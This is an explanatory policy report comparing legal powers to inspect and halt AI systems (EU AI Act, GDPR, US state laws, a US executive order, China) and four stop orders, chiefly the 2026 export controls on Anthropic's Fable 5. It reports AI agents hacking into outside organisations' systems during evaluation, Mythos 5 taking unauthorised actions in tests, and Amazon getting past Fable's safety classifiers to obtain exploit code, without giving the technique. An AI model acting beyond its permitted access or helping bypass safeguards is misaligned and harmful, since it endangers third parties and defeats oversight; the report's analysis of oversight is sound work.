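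Article 93 gives the Commission the right to control. It can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only a request to reduce a risk expressly depends on an earlier evaluation. For a withdrawal, the Commission has to show that it is "necessary and appropriate", although a court would surely want evidence. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

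The Act calls all these demands "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission requires a measure, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the leading models.

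### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission said it preferred to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and would use its formal powers where these were not enough.

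The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright, but dates them to 1 September.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that the EU AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Euronews connected the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with incidents that summer in which the companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). None of these accounts mentions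 the office evaluating a model, imposing a fine or having a model withdrawn.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were evaluating an unreleased model. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. Under the narrower reading, the Commission would have to wait for a release before it could examine some of the models that Apollo worries about most.

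The AI Office is also small for the job. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. But the office has sources of information that the companies do not control. A panel of 60 independent scientists can alert it to a systemic risk, which can prompt an evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office has also opened a confidential channel for employees of AI providers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

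### High-risk systems

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, among other uses. National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, enforce most of these rules. They can see all the documentation, as well as the data the provider used to train and test the system. They can see the source code only if they still need it to judge compliance after reviewing the documents and tests.

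An authority that finds a dangerous system must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act, the authority can ban the system in its own country. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other member states must adopt it too.

Article 14 gives the people who use the system a right to control it. The provider must design the system so that an overseer can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which the mammography experiment demonstrated. These duties would help the benefits officer, but the Act sets no minimum time per case, so her agency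 could still argue that four minutes were enough.

A person refused a benefit in a decision that used a high-risk AI system has a narrow right to inspect. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone seriously affected by such a system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right does not let the applicant see the system or require a different decision.

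Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives both dates). The right to an explanation is probably delayed too, because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

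The Omnibus did bring one change forward, and since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office, instead of national authorities, now enforces the bans for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so the same body oversees both a chatbot and its model.

### Data protection

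The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, has given people rights over automated decisions since 2018. Anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. If a computer alone made a decision with serious effects on them, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified how much a company must reveal about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

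Under Article 22, people can generally refuse to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually demand that a human intervene and contest the result. A company cannot easily avoid the article by having a human sign off on every decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court held that the agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily.

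Data protection authorities have much stronger rights. They can enter a company's premises, examine its equipment and ban it from processing personal data, which can be enough to close a service. But these powers cover only personal data, so authorities could not use them in the hospital case, where the model wrote attack code, unless its maker had also mishandled someone's data.

### California and New York

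California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down completely. The shutdown would have covered training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly independent audits. No official could have shut down a model directly, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an order.

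Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and might give the public a false sense of security.

A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires a developer with revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish its safety framework. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report on its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law has no shutdown requirement, release ban or compulsory audit.

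SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer must send the emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may black out trade secrets and sensitive details in what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. If the testers in the hospital case had worked for a developer under SB 53, the public would have learned that they took part, but the model would still have gone on sale on Monday.

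New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law drops the ban, follows California's SB 53 closely and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than SB 53 about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

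Both states dropped the rule against dangerous releases but kept the duty to inform. Even that duty may not last, because a draft bill that members of Congress circulated in June would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The federal government also wants to see models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions with the Commerce Department's testing centre, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. On 2 June President Trump directed officials to design a broader scheme in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

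Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to require a licence or approval.

Officials presented the scheme to the leading companies in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, learned some of the terms from people who knew about the briefing. The scheme apparently covers only models whose weights are private, and asks for versions as close to release as possible. During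 the review, even the developer's own staff would have limited access to the model. This would address the problem of internal use before release, but only for the last 30 days.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary only in name. His best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a general release. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models away from the public.

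Conner's organisation regularly opposes the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described the scheme to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". They are probably right about its effect on GPT-5.6. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government had real authority over that release without formal authority. The developer is worse off in one respect than under an open licensing law, which would normally set a standard, a deadline and a way to challenge decisions in court. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the order sets no timetable for the government's answers and that developers can do little to challenge a classified assessment.

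### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies promised four layers of checks, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do, during training and after release, and keep them from hacking into other systems
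2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses independently whether the controls work
4. a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes what they find

None of these layers gives anyone the power to stop a release. Suppose the testers in the hospital case had been the outside auditor. On the Thursday they would have reported the translation trick to the committee of directors, which would have had to make sure it was fixed. But the accord sets no deadline for repairs and does not make a release wait for them, so the company could still have gone ahead with the release and fixed the problem within weeks, as it had promised. Neither the auditor nor the president who signed the accord could have postponed the release. The directors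 could have, but a board usually has that power without an accord.

The accord also creates no new regulatory requirement, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), and the text says that its steps might one day become law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives no details of its members or powers.

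### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI had accepted a more definite rule a year earlier. In October 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation may pursue a social purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

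The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own release criteria. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

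The committee therefore has the power to halt a release, which the accord does not provide, and the attorneys general could presumably go to court if OpenAI abolished the committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own corporate structure, and most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when it made the undertakings. The attorneys general did not get the power to halt a release themselves.

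The committee also depends on the information that reaches it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The outside evaluators who arrived in November might help, because on paper Transluce can take disputes to the committee, which can stop a model.

### China

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Providers must assess their service's security and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials test a chatbot before they accept its filing, so providers in effect need approval before release. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

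Officials can also inspect a service once it is running. The provider must then explain where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

The same authorities hold these broad rights, but much of what they check is political. The rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a refused filing does not necessarily mean a service is dangerous. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public, which leaves the same gap around internal use as in Europe.

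### Bills before Congress

Several American bills would create legal powers, whereas the accord relies on promises. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors in both parties, would have a civilian agency oversee the most advanced models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go furthest by outlawing superintelligent AI and pausing the development of advanced systems. None of the three was law in early December.

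### The instruments compared

The table leaves out these bills but includes SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act for comparison.

| Instrument | Who holds the right | What they may see | What they may change or stop | Trigger | Appeal | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Documents, the model, source code | Require repairs, restrict, withdraw or recall | Doubts about compliance, or systemic risk | Hearing, then EU courts | Yes, since August 2026 |
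| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Documents, data, source code as a last resort | Require correction, withdraw, recall or ban | A risk or a breach | Hearing, then national courts | No, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | The deployer's overseers | Enough to understand and monitor the system | Override an output, halt the system | Their own judgement | None specified | No, from December 2027 |
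| EU AI Act, explanation | The person affected | The system's role in a decision | Nothing | A seriously harmful decision | Complaint to an authority | Probably not before December 2027 |
| GDPR, individuals | The person affected | Their data, the logic of the decision | Have a human review one decision | A fully automated decision with serious effects | Complaint or lawsuit | Yes, since 2018 |
| GDPR, authorities | Data protection authorities | Personal data, premises, equipment | Ban the processing of personal data | A complaint or their own inquiry | Courts | Yes, since 2018 |
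| California SB 1047 | Developer, auditors, attorney general | Safety plans, audit reports | Developer could shut down, court could issue an order | Unreasonable risk or a violation | Courts | No, vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | The public and state officials | Frameworks, risk reports, incidents | Nothing, fines only | A release, an incident or a set date | Courts decide on fines | Yes, since January 2026 |
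| RAISE Act as passed | New York officials | Full safety plans, incidents | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | A planned release | Courts | No, replaced by amendment |
| RAISE Act as amended | The public and New York officials | Much as under SB 53 | Nothing, fines only | Much as under SB 53 | Courts decide on fines | No, from January 2027 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | Models, for up to 30 days | Nothing formally | The developer volunteers | Little ability to challenge the assessment | Yes, details unpublished |
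| White House accord | Company teams, outside auditor, board committee | The company's controls | Committee ensures repairs, no outside stop | Continuous | None | Signed, not legally binding |
| OpenAI's undertakings | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Safety processes and practices | Require safeguards, halt a release | The committee's judgement | None specified | Yes, since October 2025 |
| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Data sources, labelling, algorithms | Refuse a filing, suspend a service | A public launch or a violation | Administrative review or courts | Yes, since August 2023 |

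Three of these rows cover public authorities that can already, by law, both examine an AI system and take it out of use: the European Commission, Europe's data protection authorities and the Chinese regulators. The US rules in force give outsiders information but no formal power to stop a model, and the only body in the US rows that can halt a release belongs to the developer. Individuals can at most obtain an explanation and a review of a single decision.

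The table covers only instruments that concern AI or automated decisions, so it understates the American government's powers. For example, the export-control law that the government used against Anthropic in June was not written for chatbots.

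## Orders that stopped AI systems, 2023 to 2026

In June 2026 the American government used its export-control law to take two of Anthropic's models out of use for more than two weeks. Italy's data protection authority had similarly stopped ChatGPT in 2023. California suspended Cruise's driverless taxi permits in 2023 and barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways in November 2026. The four orders differed in what the authority had seen, what legal power it used, how much it stopped and what it required before the company could resume.

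### Testing before the release of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting faults in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that detect hacking requests and block the answer. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

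Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic expected people to find narrower tricks and said so at launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

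Two days after the release, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials even though Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

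Amazon was in a similar position to the testers in the hospital case, who found a fault but could not stop the sale. But Amazon took its finding to people who had the power to act on it.

### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's side, the government telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it did not describe. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours asking. Anthropic kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that required a government licence "until further notice" before any foreign national anywhere could have access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report, which News Times carried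 as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Automated jobs stopped partway through and businesses hurried to switch to rival models, some of them Chinese, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in his country had been using Fable.

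The government could have drawn the order more narrowly. The bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, so it changed little about Mythos, which trusted organisations were already using with fewer safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares several possible controls. A control on the weights alone would not have affected customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would have shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom might have been needed to repair the fault. A control on particular dangerous outputs would have addressed the government's concern more directly. A ban on all foreign access makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block those outputs, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

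### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

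A company needs an export licence only if it exports something. American law also counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to citizens of every country.

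The government's best reply is probably that access can pass on some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The essay argues that the rules on deemed exports already exempt compiled programs, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the original code from them.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority plausible, but he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on the question, and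 the next company to receive such a letter will have to obey it or risk prosecution under a law whose reach is unclear.

### What each side says

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or started fixing the problem. On this account, officials were reacting to the company's attitude as well as to the model.

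People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything and say that the first call contained no details to act on. The company argues that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that, in the company's tests, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

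If this is right, the order prevented very little harm, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product and badly wanted this result. But it named the models, so anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the test.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, is the closest to an independent reader of that report. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the report described routine defensive work and that any attempt to block such work would only weaken the model for defenders. She is not neutral, because Anthropic chose to show her the report and she had signed an open letter against the order. But she has worked for years on export rules for hacking tools and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed the letter, according to IAPP's *The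 global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

*Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* (Center for AI Safety) is more open to the government's case. It argues that if people could easily defeat Fable's safeguards, the danger might be large enough to prompt intervention in any other technology. That seems correct, but the public could not check whether the safeguards were easy to defeat. "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this," Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security company Veracode, told Fortune (2026).

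Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Commerce Department's testing centre carries out such assessments. The letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, which left little time to repeat Amazon's work, although the centre may have learned a good deal from earlier tests. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, but it is the company's account of what the researchers thought.

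Another possible explanation for the order is that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected this, but it could not find out why, and Anthropic says the White House never mentioned it. Others saw the order as revenge for the quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection to the quarrel. Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but his department had not issued it.

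### The return of both models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could decide who got it.

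Fable still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Some websites date the return to 18 June, but the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows that members of Congress were still questioning the restriction that day.

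Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the user's request to Opus 4.8. Amazon's testers helped improve the safeguards, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Moussouris was at least partly right about the downside of a repair.

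Lutnick lifted the controls in return for three promises from Anthropic. It would search for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about any malicious activity, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic says it also promised to give government testers expanded early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, along with access to its safeguards and help from Anthropic staff. The company will also warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes and provide computing power for government research.

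With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first item. The two sides had no such scale on 12 June, so they had no agreed way to argue about whether the finding justified a stop.

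### Whether the order caused the promises

The order was a use of control that ended in more inspection, but early access would probably have grown without it. Anthropic writes that its commitments reflect existing work as well as new proposals. It had been working with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and had spent ten weeks helping officials with the approach behind the June executive order, which asks developers for early access. Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find too dangerous.

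Other promises look like direct responses to it. The new classifier deals with the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic is also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, after the two sides disagreed about how hard its executives had been to reach one Friday. Anthropic had a strong motive to settle because it had already filed papers to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that a government able to switch off the company's models at will could stand in the way of the sale.

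OpenAI is a rough comparison because it limited GPT-5.6 after a request, without an order. *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (Center for AI Safety) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was working with the government on a repeatable process for releases. Perhaps officials would have asked every leading developer to hold back a release that summer, or perhaps OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler encouraged the second reading when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path.

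The order probably sped up plans for early access and added some specific duties about jailbreaks. Anthropic's correspondence with the government from before 12 June would settle much of this. If Anthropic had already offered expanded testing of safeguards and staff to help with it, the order mainly made these happen sooner.

The extra access went to the American government, which had just shown that it could stop a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September Anthropic declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had let the institute test Mythos 5. The institute had recently reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during its tests, and Anthropic may have had reasons for declining that were unrelated to the events of June.

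Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that the order would discourage developers from being open with the government. Aghion and Tirole's theory partly supports this, because a developer has less reason to volunteer information to someone who can overrule it. The settlement seems to count against his worry, but promises of access are public, so they are easier to observe than anything a developer decides to withhold.

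### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted on much less technical evidence and had not tested the model. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante looked at what OpenAI told users and found no proper notice about the use of their data, no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the model, and no check on users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people.

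On 30 March the authority's president signed an urgent order under the GDPR that temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of personal data from people in Italy. He did not order OpenAI to switch off the chatbot, but the chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day. Unlike the American order, this one did not shut out the rest of the world, because a company can estimate a user's location from their internet address far more easily than it can establish their nationality. Some Italians got around the block, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the use of tools for evading such restrictions rose significantly.

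In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, rely on a different legal basis for using it, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. The Garante allowed more time for a stronger age check. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after withdrawing it.

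OpenAI maintained throughout that it complied with the law. Its changes were modest, since clicking a button to confirm one's age proves little, but people far beyond Italy could use the new form to object to training. The authority kept investigating after the service returned and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The company called the fine disproportionate and appealed. Neither side therefore had to concede the legal argument for the stop to be lifted, which may be why lifting it took only weeks.

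### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Officials learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video at the first meeting.

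The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service on 24 October, with immediate effect and no end date. Its rules allowed this if the cars were unsafe or if the company had misrepresented safety information, and the DMV relied on both grounds. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. To get its permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had dealt with the problems.

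A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably interfered. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. The staff at the meeting relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it, and did not correct the officials' impression afterwards. The firm blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find an intention to deceive. Cruise paid for the report, so its findings deserve some caution. In November 2024, the company admitted in a criminal settlement that it had given federal investigators a false report about the crash.

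Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision. These steps dealt with the immediate danger within weeks, but Cruise never regained its permits. General Motors gave up on the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

A software update can fix a car's behaviour, but it gives a regulator no reason to trust the next video the company provides. The FAA and the nuclear regulator had also depended on companies that misled them, and they let the 737 MAX and Davis-Besse keep operating. California treated the discovery of missing information as a reason to halt operations. A rule that allows this gives companies a much stronger reason not to conceal information, because a company that gets caught can lose its permission to operate as well as pay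 a fine.

### Waymo on the freeway

California's order against Waymo is the most limited of the four. On 11 November 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's permits specify where driverless cars may operate, so the state could ban them from freeways and still allow them on other roads.

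Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still operating on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). To return to the freeways, the company will presumably have to show that its cars recognise closures and obey the police.

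Waymo says that there were no injuries or collisions. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is a good argument against taking the cars off every road, since some passengers would instead travel with worse drivers. It is a weaker argument about freeway closures, which are so rare that the average would barely change even if the cars handled them badly and endangered workers on foot in the closed lanes.

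### The four orders compared

| Order | What the authority had seen | Legal power | What stopped | To resume | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tests before release, then Amazon's report | Export controls | Both models, for all users | A new safeguard and promises, with no published list beforehand | 19 days for Fable |
| ChatGPT in Italy | A data leak, OpenAI's notices to users | Data protection law | The service in Italy | A published list of changes | Four weeks |
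| Cruise | An injury, at first an incomplete video | Driverless permits | Driverless cars in California, then nationwide by choice | Satisfy the DMV | Never resumed |
| Waymo | Cars entering a closed freeway | Driverless permits | Freeway rides in California, then nationwide by choice | Presumably show that the cars obey closures | Began in November 2026 |

California had licensed the activity it stopped, so it could suspend only the part that worried it. The other two authorities had to use laws written for a wider purpose. This mattered less for Italy, because its objections were about personal data. The American government was worried about hacking, but its order restricted access by nationality. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so the order cut off everyone, including American hospitals and programmers. If Anthropic had been able to check, American criminals would still have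 had access.

The cases also show that a company can switch off a hosted system within hours and restore it within weeks. All four companies ran their own systems and obeyed the orders, so the cases don't show how an order would work against a model whose weights anyone can download.

The four cases also cannot show whether authorities generally stop AI systems too readily or too late, because in all of them somebody gave an order. Officials may have considered many other stops and decided against them, rightly or wrongly, and those decisions seldom become public unless a disaster follows. A list of formal orders would leave out even the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, which kept the model from most users for about two weeks.

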